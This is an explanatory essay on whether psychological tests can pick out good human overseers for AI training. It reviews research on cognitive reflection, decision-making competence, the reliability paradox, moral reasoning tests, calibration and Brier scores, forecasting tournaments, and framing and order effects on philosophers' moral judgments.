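The CRT uses trick questions, but most decisions don't involve tricks. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) looked at 249 people who had each chosen between two stocks 250 times. For every choice, they saw four predictions, along with how often each source was right, and they earned money when they picked the stock that probability theory favoured. Their scores on a seven-question CRT correlated at 0.32 with the share of choices they got right. But CRT scores also correlated at 0.62 with intelligence, and once Glöckner and Jekel accounted for intelligence, age and sex, the CRT's weight fell to 0.14, which could be chance (p = 0.063).

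People with high CRT scores didn't take longer over their choices or describe themselves as noticeably more prudent or more careful about mistakes. People who took longer did do better (r = 0.40), but they weren't especially likely to have high CRT scores. The CRT seems to measure a knack for spotting errors more than a habit of taking care, which would also fit Meyer and colleagues' results.

Knowledge of the subject can matter even when CRT scores are equal. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, asked 30 doctors and 56 students how likely a patient is to be ill after a positive test. Suppose 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and a test catches 80% of infections but flags 2% of healthy people. Testing all 10,000 would produce about 4 true positives and 200 false ones, so only about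 2% of people who test positive are infected. At least 65% of participants got each question wrong.

Hefter and colleagues weighted each answer by confidence, from −4 for a mistake made with certainty to +4 for a correct answer given with certainty. People with higher CRT scores did better. But specialists and senior doctors also did better than junior doctors, averaging −0.15 compared with −1.24, even though the two groups had the same average CRT score. One group had only 19 doctors and the other 11, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The three-question CRT they used was a rough measure, with an alpha of 0.62. Alpha estimates reliability from a single sitting by checking how well people's answers to different questions correlate, and testers usually want at least 0.7. The seven-question version in Glöckner and Jekel's study only just reached that.

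### Asking people how they think

Scales of actively open-minded thinking take a more direct approach, with people rating how far they agree with statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Strong agreement raises the score, while thinking that changing your mind is a sign of weakness lowers it. Unlike the CRT, the scales cover what a person does with evidence against an opinion she already holds. The superforecasters whom Mellers and colleagues studied were more open-minded than the average forecaster, so the trait is at least associated with accuracy about world events.

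Anyone applying to be an overseer can see which answers the employer wants. Even applicants who answer honestly may believe in weighing opposing evidence but seldom do it. A developer would learn more by showing overseers a good argument against an approval they have just given and recording what they do next.

### Batteries of decision tasks

Other tests check directly whether people make these mistakes. The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, or A-DMC, has six parts. *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, an entry in the UBC Sauder business school's directory of tests, gives sample questions. In one, a pesticide threatens 1,200 endangered animals. Option A saves 600 for certain, while option B has a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. Later, people see the same choice described by how many animals will die. The less their preference changes, the higher their score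 for resisting framing.

In another part, people mark statements such as "Alcohol causes dehydration" as true or false and say how sure they are. The score is 1 minus the gap between their average confidence and the share they get right, so someone who is 90% sure on average and right 70% of the time scores 0.80. The remaining parts assess whether people can apply a stated rule for choosing a product, give probabilities that are consistent with one another, estimate how many of their peers would condone things like stealing, and ignore money or effort they can't get back.

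The total score correlates at 0.61 with a standard test of abstract reasoning and at 0.50 with reading comprehension. It correlates at 0.29 with avoiding bad life outcomes such as bankruptcy or type 2 diabetes, so it accounts for about 8% of the differences between people in those outcomes. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-making competence*, report that this link remains after controlling for both kinds of intelligence, socio-economic status and demographics. They created the battery, and people reported their own bad outcomes, but few of the other tests have been compared with anything so far from the laboratory.

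Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a much larger battery in 2016, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. It has twenty subtests on topics such as probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence, financial knowledge and belief in conspiracy theories, along with questionnaires, including one on open-minded thinking. Stanovich and his colleagues hold that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. A total score across such varied subtests would be most useful if people who avoid one kind of mistake also tend to avoid the others.

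They do, but only slightly. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) found an average correlation of 0.15 between the six parts of the A-DMC, so scores on one part typically account for about 2% of the differences in scores on another. A model with one general factor fitted the scores well, which the researchers take as support for a single underlying competence. But earlier analyses of the same battery found more than one factor, and nobody could interpret those factors clearly. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also report that older adults are worse than younger ones at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs, which suggests that these two skills depend on different things.

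Parker and colleagues also compared the scores of 146 people who had taken a version for teenagers at 19 and the adult version at 30.

| Part of the battery | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | 0.55 |
| Recognising social norms | 0.29 |
| Resisting sunk costs | 0.18 |
| Resisting framing | 0.17 |
| Consistent probabilities | 0.07 |
| Over- or underconfidence | −0.03 |
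| Total score | 0.50 |

Total scores at 19 and 30 had a correlation of 0.50, which is impressive for a paper-and-pencil test over eleven years. But the most stable part of the test, applying decision rules, is also more closely related to intelligence than resisting sunk costs. Without the decision-rules part, the correlation for the total falls to 0.35. A developer would be most interested in framing and overconfidence, and scores on these at 19 only weakly predicted scores at 30.

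The low correlation for framing may be due to poor measurement. The teenage version used only five pairs of questions and had a reliability (alpha) of 0.19, against 0.70 for the adult version. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.17/√(0.19 × 0.70), or about 0.47. The same correction makes little difference for overconfidence, because both versions measured it fairly reliably (0.76 and 0.80) and the correlation was still about zero. But the two versions used different statements, and a person can be overconfident about drugs and alcohol at 19 without being overconfident about finances at 30.

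### Why a bias that everyone has is hard to rank people by

Framing effects are among the best-established findings in psychology, so it may seem odd that they are hard to use as a test. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why this happens. An experimenter wants an effect that nearly everybody shows to about the same degree, because it will turn up in every study. Someone choosing between people wants them to differ. Hedge and colleagues measured reliability as

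reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

The top line contains only the real differences between people. If these are small, reliability is low, however large the average effect.

Suppose a developer has overseers rate medical advice out of 100, once when it mentions a 90% survival rate and once when it mentions a 10% death rate. The gap between the two ratings is an overseer's framing effect. The developer also measures how many extra points each overseer gives to longer replies. Suppose also that measurement error is the same in both tests and nothing changes between sessions.

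| | Framing | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias, in points | 20 | 5 |
| Variance between overseers | 4 | 64 |
| Error variance | 16 | 16 |
| Reliability | 4/20 = 0.20 | 64/80 = 0.80 |

With 50 overseers, the average framing effect would be more than 30 standard errors above zero, and the average preference for length only about 4. An experimenter would therefore much rather study framing, but a single test ranks individual overseers less reliably on framing than on length. If two overseers have true framing effects of 18 and 22, one standard deviation either side of the average, and the errors follow a bell curve, the test will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. For two overseers one standard deviation either side of the average preference for length, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

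Hedge and colleagues found the same pattern in real tasks, which students took twice about three weeks apart. In one task, people see a large letter made of small letters and usually respond faster to the large one. That effect was strong in both sessions, but its reliability was 0. The Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, had a reliability of 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. A questionnaire about impulsiveness, designed to measure differences between people, had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91. The letter and Stroop tasks measure fractions of a second, and moral judgments may vary more from person to person, but the formula applies to both.

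Low reliability also makes a test harder to validate. Suppose that overseers' true framing effects correlate at 0.5 with how often their approvals are mistaken, and that the developer measures mistakes with a reliability of 0.8. If the framing test has a reliability of 0.2, the developer will see a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2. The developer might then drop a test that measures something important.

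Redesigning the tests can help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes new versions of the Stroop and similar tasks that reliably measured differences between people in under 100 trials. The A-DMC's framing score improved after its designers used more pairs of questions, a single type of framing and a six-point scale. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that unreliable measures make differences between groups look smaller too, so comparing groups doesn't avoid the problem, although some researchers have suggested that it does.

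If almost every overseer has the same bias to about the same degree, a developer using even a perfect test would find hardly anyone better to select. Averaging their judgments wouldn't remove a shared bias either, so the developer would have to change how it presents the replies to overseers, for instance by always giving both the survival rate and the death rate.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Psychologists have also tried to measure how well people reason about right and wrong. In the Moral Judgment Interview, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's work, an interviewer describes a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife. A scorer then assigns a stage of moral development, based more on the person's reasons than on their verdict. The Sociomoral Reflection Measure is a shorter written test in which people explain why things like keeping promises matter. In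 James Rest's Defining Issues Test, people read a dilemma and rank a list of considerations by importance. They score higher if they rank appeals to general principles above appeals to self-interest or existing law. The list includes some lofty but meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, collected results from studies that gave people such tests twice. The correlation between the two sittings was 0.44 for the Moral Judgment Interview and 0.72 for the short form of the Sociomoral Reflection Measure. If scores follow a bell curve, about 65% of the people who scored in the top half on the interview would do so again, compared with 50% by chance. For the short form, about 76% would. A developer that used the interview to choose overseers would pick a noticeably different panel if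 it repeated the interviews.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 between the same people's scores at different sittings, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. The questionnaire can show that an overseer cares more about loyalty than fairness, but it has no correct answers and doesn't measure whether that makes her a better or worse judge.

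The Defining Issues Test and Kohlberg's interview rank people using a theory of which moral reasons are better. Kohlberg put universal principles above loyalty and obedience to law, so a thoughtful person who gives great weight to loyalty will score lower, even though many moral traditions support her view. Using these scores to pick out good judges therefore means choosing them partly for their moral views, a circularity that Rawls tried to avoid.

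### Reflective people with different values

The CRT and the decision batteries mostly avoid this problem because they measure reasoning on other subjects. These tests would help identify people with sound values if reflection led people towards the same moral conclusions. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that all reflective people had largely recognised a connection between right action and happiness. Nick Byrd, who led the think-aloud research, disputes this in a blog post collected on the page *One Way To Do Philosophy*. He found that people who had a philosophy PhD or were working towards one scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the CRT than others. But in a 2009 survey of about 1,000 philosophers, 25.9% leaned towards ethical theories based on duties, 23.6% towards those based on consequences and 18.2% towards those based on virtue.

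This evidence is weaker than it looks. An advantage of 0.32 standard deviations means a randomly chosen philosopher would outscore a randomly chosen non-philosopher only about 59% of the time. Philosophers who disagree about theory can still agree on most cases, since all three kinds of theory usually condemn cruelty and fraud. Despite their higher average scores, philosophers also seem about as susceptible to framing effects as other people.

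Byrd also found that philosophers who gave more of the tempting wrong answers on the CRT were slightly less willing to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five (d = 0.15). Careful thinking may lead people to divert the trolley, which could give a developer a reason to prefer overseers who would do so. Or high scorers may share a preference for calculation that suits the CRT's bat-and-ball problem better than a decision about killing someone. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would already need to know whether diverting the trolley is right.

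## Does accuracy about one's own confidence show good judgment?

Thoughtful people disagree about ethics, so a developer might choose overseers by a more modest standard than correct values, such as whether they know how far to trust their own answers. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated people would improve training. The answer depends on what calibration shows about a person, and much of the evidence on that comes from forecasting tournaments.

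### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure of how accurate a person's stated confidence is is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. A person states a probability p that a claim is true, and the score for that claim is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average over many claims. A perfect score is 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

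People can't expect to improve their Brier score, where lower is better, by overstating or understating their confidence. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. She would expect 0.30 if she claimed to be certain it was true, and 0.25 if she said 50%.

Suppose two overseers, Ruth and Omar, check a batch of claims, half of which are true. Ruth gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. Omar gives half of the claims a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and he leans the right way 80% of the time in both groups. Ruth is perfectly calibrated and Omar is overconfident, but Omar has the better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.25 (lower is better).

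To see why, sort each person's answers into groups by the probability they stated. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of claims and the share of those claims that are true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, so it measures discrimination. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of true claims, so it is the same for everyone who judges the same claims.

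| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Omar's overconfidence worsens his score by only 0.01, and the developer can correct for it by reading his 90% as 80% and his 10% as 20%. This correction works as long as he is overconfident to the same degree on new claims. No correction would help with Ruth, whose answers don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

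### Telling true from false, and knowing when you have

The share of claims a person gets right depends partly on how readily she accepts them. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates this readiness from her ability to tell true claims from false ones. It measures the ability with d-prime:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Omar accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so his d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. A third overseer, Ines, accepts 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Only 72.5% of her answers are right, compared with 80% of Omar's, but her d′ is 1.64. She can tell the claims apart almost as well as he can and just needs to be stricter.

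A related measure, meta-d′, concerns whether people know when they have judged correctly. It is the d′ that would produce the pattern of confidence a person actually shows. Suppose Omar, whose d′ is 1.68, judges 200 claims and marks half of his answers "sure" and half "unsure". If his confidence draws on all the information behind his answers, the theory predicts that he will be right on about 92 of the 100 sure ones and 68 of the 100 unsure ones, and his meta-d′ will also be 1.68. If he were right on 80 in each group, his meta-d′ would be 0. His d′ would be the same in both cases, but a developer who kept only the sure answers would have 92% correct labels in the first case and 80% in the second.

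Meta-d′ doesn't depend on how confident a person is in general. If Omar became ten points more confident in every answer, his calibration would get worse and his meta-d′ would stay the same. A developer who wants to know which labels to double-check should therefore measure meta-d′ as well as calibration.

### Finding good forecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to predict world events. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts with the Brier rule. It outperformed the other four teams by so much that IARPA stopped funding them after two years.

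*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of the forecasters over the first two years and 199 questions. Their average Brier score was about 0.15, compared with 0.27 for someone who gives every possible outcome the same probability. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are half the published ones. The forecasters were not typical of the public. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and the group did about as well on the Cognitive Reflection Test as students at MIT.

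At the end of each season, the project put its superforecasters, the top 2%, in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that most didn't fall back towards the average in either of the next two years. They would have if they had reached the top by luck. But they were now working together, and the paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

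Differences in skill also lasted among the other forecasters. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered only about 15 questions on average. Over the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy. Teamwork may explain some of that gap, because people in teams were more accurate and usually stayed in teams the next year.

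In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) avoided that problem by studying 515 forecasters from the project who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on the two halves. Estimates of how well skill lasts from year to year are lower. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65, while Atanasov and Himmelstein cite correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. A developer who picked overseers this way would do much better than chance but would need to retest them.

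Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared ways of predicting who would be accurate. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. If a measure came from the forecasts themselves, they calculated it on one half of the questions and tested it against accuracy on the other half.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half | 0.74 |
| Staying close to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
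| Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Scale of actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, predicted forecasters' accuracy better than calibration did. Poor measurement can't explain much of the difference, because the two measures were about equally reliable (0.74 and 0.67). Atanasov and Himmelstein argue that most forecasters were already fairly well calibrated, so the best ones stood out by their discrimination.

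Closeness to the crowd is a convenient measure because a tester can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome. It works when the crowd is usually close to right, as it was here, but it has the same weakness as any ranking by agreement.

Mellers and colleagues found that intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. This fits a possibility they had wondered about, that practice would narrow the gap between more and less intelligent forecasters. A developer who chose overseers by their first week's work might therefore favour quick learners over people who would do just as well after a few months.

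Tournaments take months, so researchers have looked for a shorter test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. This is surprisingly high, because people's accuracy on one set of about 20 questions correlates at only 0.74 with their accuracy on another. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, which would suit a developer who wants to screen people out.

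### Is calibration a general trait?

A calibration test would be most useful to a developer if people who know their limits in one subject also know them in others. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the Good Judgment Project. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. That is impressive because the questions ranged from papal elections to the price of oil, and IARPA had chosen ones that were hard to predict.

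People were worst calibrated when they claimed to be certain. Events that forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time, while events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. A developer who kept only the labels that overseers were certain about might therefore get worse labels than one who also accepted "almost sure".

Overconfidence also takes different forms, and a person can have one without another. In the second year, Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to place themselves in one of five equal bands of expertise, relative to others answering the same question. An accurate group would have averaged 3, but the forecasters averaged 2.44. They underrated themselves relative to others while slightly overrating their chances of being right. Asking applicants whether they are better than average would therefore be a poor test of how overconfident they are in their answers.

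In an earlier study of political experts, published in 2005, Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, tested more directly whether calibration on one kind of question carries over to another. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' calibration within their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. For discrimination, the correlation was 0.31. Calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. Measurement error lowers all of these figures. If Tetlock's measures of calibration had a reliability of 0.67, as in the later study, the 0.39 correlation would be about 0.58 without the error.

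The link is much weaker when the tasks differ more. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, people took a political knowledge quiz and said how sure they were of each answer. Those who were overconfident on the quiz were only slightly less accurate forecasters, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15, even though the quiz and the forecasts were both about politics. In the decision-making tests that Parker and colleagues studied, overconfidence at 19 didn't predict overconfidence at 30.

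Calibration seems to be partly a general trait and partly a skill learned for particular kinds of questions. Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year. Experience alone did less than one might expect, since forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first. A developer should therefore test overseers on material that resembles the work they will do. A geography quiz would be weak evidence of how far to trust someone's confidence in medical claims, and probably weaker evidence for moral ones.

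### Accurate people who disagree

Forecasters can remain divided when nobody can check the answers that matter most. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The two sides discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

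By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on these. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with people's views of the long-term risks, and found that every correlation was close to zero.

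The study couldn't test whether accurate short-term forecasters are closer to the correct long-term answers, because those answers are still unknown. Short-term accuracy may therefore still be useful for judging long-term risks. The study does show that a developer couldn't have settled the disagreement by following the people with the best record, because those people disagreed too. The participants also had similar records, which are hard to separate with 38 questions. A wider range of people might have shown a stronger pattern.

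A good general record can also hide weakness on one subject. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. All four questions depended on how fast AI improved, so the errors amount to little more than a single mistake, but it concerns the same technology that an overseer of AI systems would have to judge.

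AI systems have since become very good forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. A score of zero means the teams are level, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they scored −0.26 that summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still had an edge, and four of the ten beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts AI models about level with the best human forecasters on a separate benchmark.

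Developers can now get good probabilities for events from AI systems. Human overseers are harder to replace on questions about what people value, and a forecasting record is least informative about a person's judgment on those questions.

### What would count as being right about a value?

An overseer may be 80% sure that a chatbot's false assurance to a grieving man is acceptable, but no later event will show whether she was right, so nobody can calculate her Brier score. AISI's agenda avoids this problem by assuming that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know. That assumption is reasonable for computer code, which either works or doesn't, but less obviously so for a lie meant to comfort someone.

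A tester can still score the factual part of a value judgment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that people's values are entangled with many facts about the world. The overseer may approve the lie because she thinks the man will never discover it and would blame himself for years if he knew the truth. The tester could ask her for the probability of each outcome in cases like this one, then follow up with the people involved to find out what happened. A well-calibrated overseer would less often approve a harmful reply because she misjudged its consequences. But two overseers could agree that the man has a 30% chance of finding out and still disagree about whether to lie to him.

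Sometimes a community's opinion can serve as the correct answer. Irving and Askell describe a trust game in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. In some communities the right answer may be at least half, which a researcher can learn by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return. An overseer could predict their answers and state her confidence, and the tester could score her against what they say. This would be a fair test for an overseer whose job is to report local norms, but it wouldn't show whether those norms are good. A reformer who rejects a cruel custom could also predict her neighbours' answers perfectly.

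If the aim is to learn the overseer's own values, her later view may be the best available substitute for an event to check her confidence against.

1. The overseer approves or rejects a set of replies at her normal speed.
2. For each one, she states the probability that she will give the same verdict after thinking it over properly.
3. Some weeks later, the tester shows her the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, gives her plenty of time and asks again.
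4. The tester sets y to 1 if her verdict is the same and 0 if it has changed, then calculates her Brier score.

The total score would reward stubbornness. An overseer who never changes her mind could say 100% every time and get a perfect 0. A colleague who reverses one verdict in five, and says 80% every time, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16. The colleague's score comes from base uncertainty, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In a forecasting tournament base uncertainty is equal for all because everyone faces the same events, but in this test it depends on how often each person changes her mind. The tester should therefore leave it out and look at calibration error and resolution separately. The stubborn overseer would have a resolution of zero, like Ruth, because there are no reversals for her to foresee.

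Making the prediction could also influence the later verdict. Someone who has said she is 95% sure to stick with an approval may stick with it to avoid looking foolish. The tester could reduce this problem by not paying for accurate predictions and by including some replies she made no predictions about. A harder problem is that the tester chooses the arguments. If they are lopsided, an overseer might correctly predict that they will change her mind, and so score well despite being easily led.

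An overseer who did well despite these difficulties would show that she can tell which of her quick approvals would survive reflection. A developer could then train on the approvals she expects to keep and give her more time for the others. Her result would also be a first step towards finding "superjudges", the oversight equivalent of superforecasters. But a person with cruel values could predict her own considered verdicts just as accurately, so the test couldn't show that those verdicts deserve to be followed.

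There may not be a single considered verdict to predict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises doubts about whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, citing Robert Sugden's objection that a human being isn't a perfectly rational creature trapped inside an error-prone psychology. Suppose two equally fair rounds of reflection would lead the overseer to opposite conclusions about the lie, depending on which argument she heard first. Her most accurate prediction would then be 50%, and she would score 0.25, the same as Ruth, even if she understood herself perfectly.

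## Do good judges answer the same when a question is reworded or reordered?

An overseer's verdict on a comforting lie may depend on which argument she hears first. She will rarely notice this, because she hears the arguments in only one order. A tester can check by asking her two versions of a question that describe the same situation but differ in wording or order. If she approves of the lie in one version and rejects it in the other, one of her answers must be wrong.

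### Saved or left to die

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. In it, officials expect a disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. One group of participants read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second, as McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*.

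To test a person, the tester gives her both versions of many such problems and calculates the share of pairs on which her answers match. Someone who tossed a coin each time would match on about half the pairs, so a good score has to be well above 50%. The two versions should be far enough apart that she doesn't recognise the second. People sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same, so the tester should also repeat some questions word for word and compare how often her answers change with and without rewording.

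Researchers have seldom given the same people both versions of a question. Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 used a different group for each version, and only 19 used the same people for both. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparing groups can't accurately show how far framing affects moral judgments. They tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgments.

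### Do philosophers resist it?

If careful thinking helps, philosophers who specialise in ethics should do well on such a test. Some philosophers assume it does. According to the expertise defence, as Rini describes it, philosophical training makes professionals' intuitions more reliable, so experiments on ordinary people don't discredit those intuitions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The other version was either a push case, in which someone saves the five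 by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, or a drop case, in which a lever drops a person there. Participants then answered two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described how many people would be saved, and the other how many would die.

The order of the trolley cases mainly affected ratings of the switch case. Its average rating was 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came after the push case, while the push case's rating hardly changed. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to condemn diverting the boxcar too, but people who had just accepted diverting it still condemned the push. As a result, 45% rated the two cases the same when the push case came first, and only 24% did when the switch case came first.

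The table shows how much each group's answers depended on the version they saw. The figures for the disease and meltdown problems include only the one each person answered first.

| Answer | Version that favours it | Other version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | 79% ("die") | 32% ("saved") | 47 points |
| Other academics choosing the risky programme | 83% ("die") | 43% ("saved") | 40 points |
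| Ethics professors rating both trolley cases the same | 56% (switch second) | 26% (switch first) | 30 points |
| All other philosophers rating both trolley cases the same | 52% (switch second) | 42% (switch first) | 10 points |

Neither difference between groups was statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that philosophers are worse than other academics or that ethicists are worse than other philosophers. But the study was large enough to detect a fairly small advantage for philosophers over other academics, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found none. The comparisons among philosophers are less certain because only 99 ethics professors contributed to the trolley figures.

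Among the philosophers, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the principle behind it, and 20% claimed expertise. Question order affected both groups at least as much as it affected their colleagues. A developer would therefore learn little by asking overseers whether their views are settled.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This doubled the median time on the first trolley case, from 49 seconds to 98, and made participants less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% compared with 54%). But order and wording influenced them as much as they influenced the other participants. Longer thought might still help, since 98 seconds is much less than the unlimited reflection that Irving and Askell imagine.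 However, 98 seconds is probably more than an overseer with forty comparisons to finish would spend on each.

### Principles that follow the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which cases were presented could affect philosophers' general principles as well as their verdicts on particular cases. They asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the hiker is worse than diverting the boxcar.

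Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when the order of both encouraged people to treat them the same. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suggests that order influenced some philosophers' verdicts and that they then chose a principle to justify them.

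The 2015 study did not reproduce this result. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second, and the margin of error excludes a gap as large as the original 16 points. But unlike the original, this study put the disease and meltdown problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, required half the participants to reflect, and left out the moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers who hadn't heard of the earlier research took a version close to the original, too few to settle the matter. The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

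### A small advantage for ethicists

Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of biases on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others read that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Another scenario was a version of the disease problem, and the remaining three concerned mental accounting, the difference between judging one's own acts and other people's, and the effect of adding an irrelevant option.

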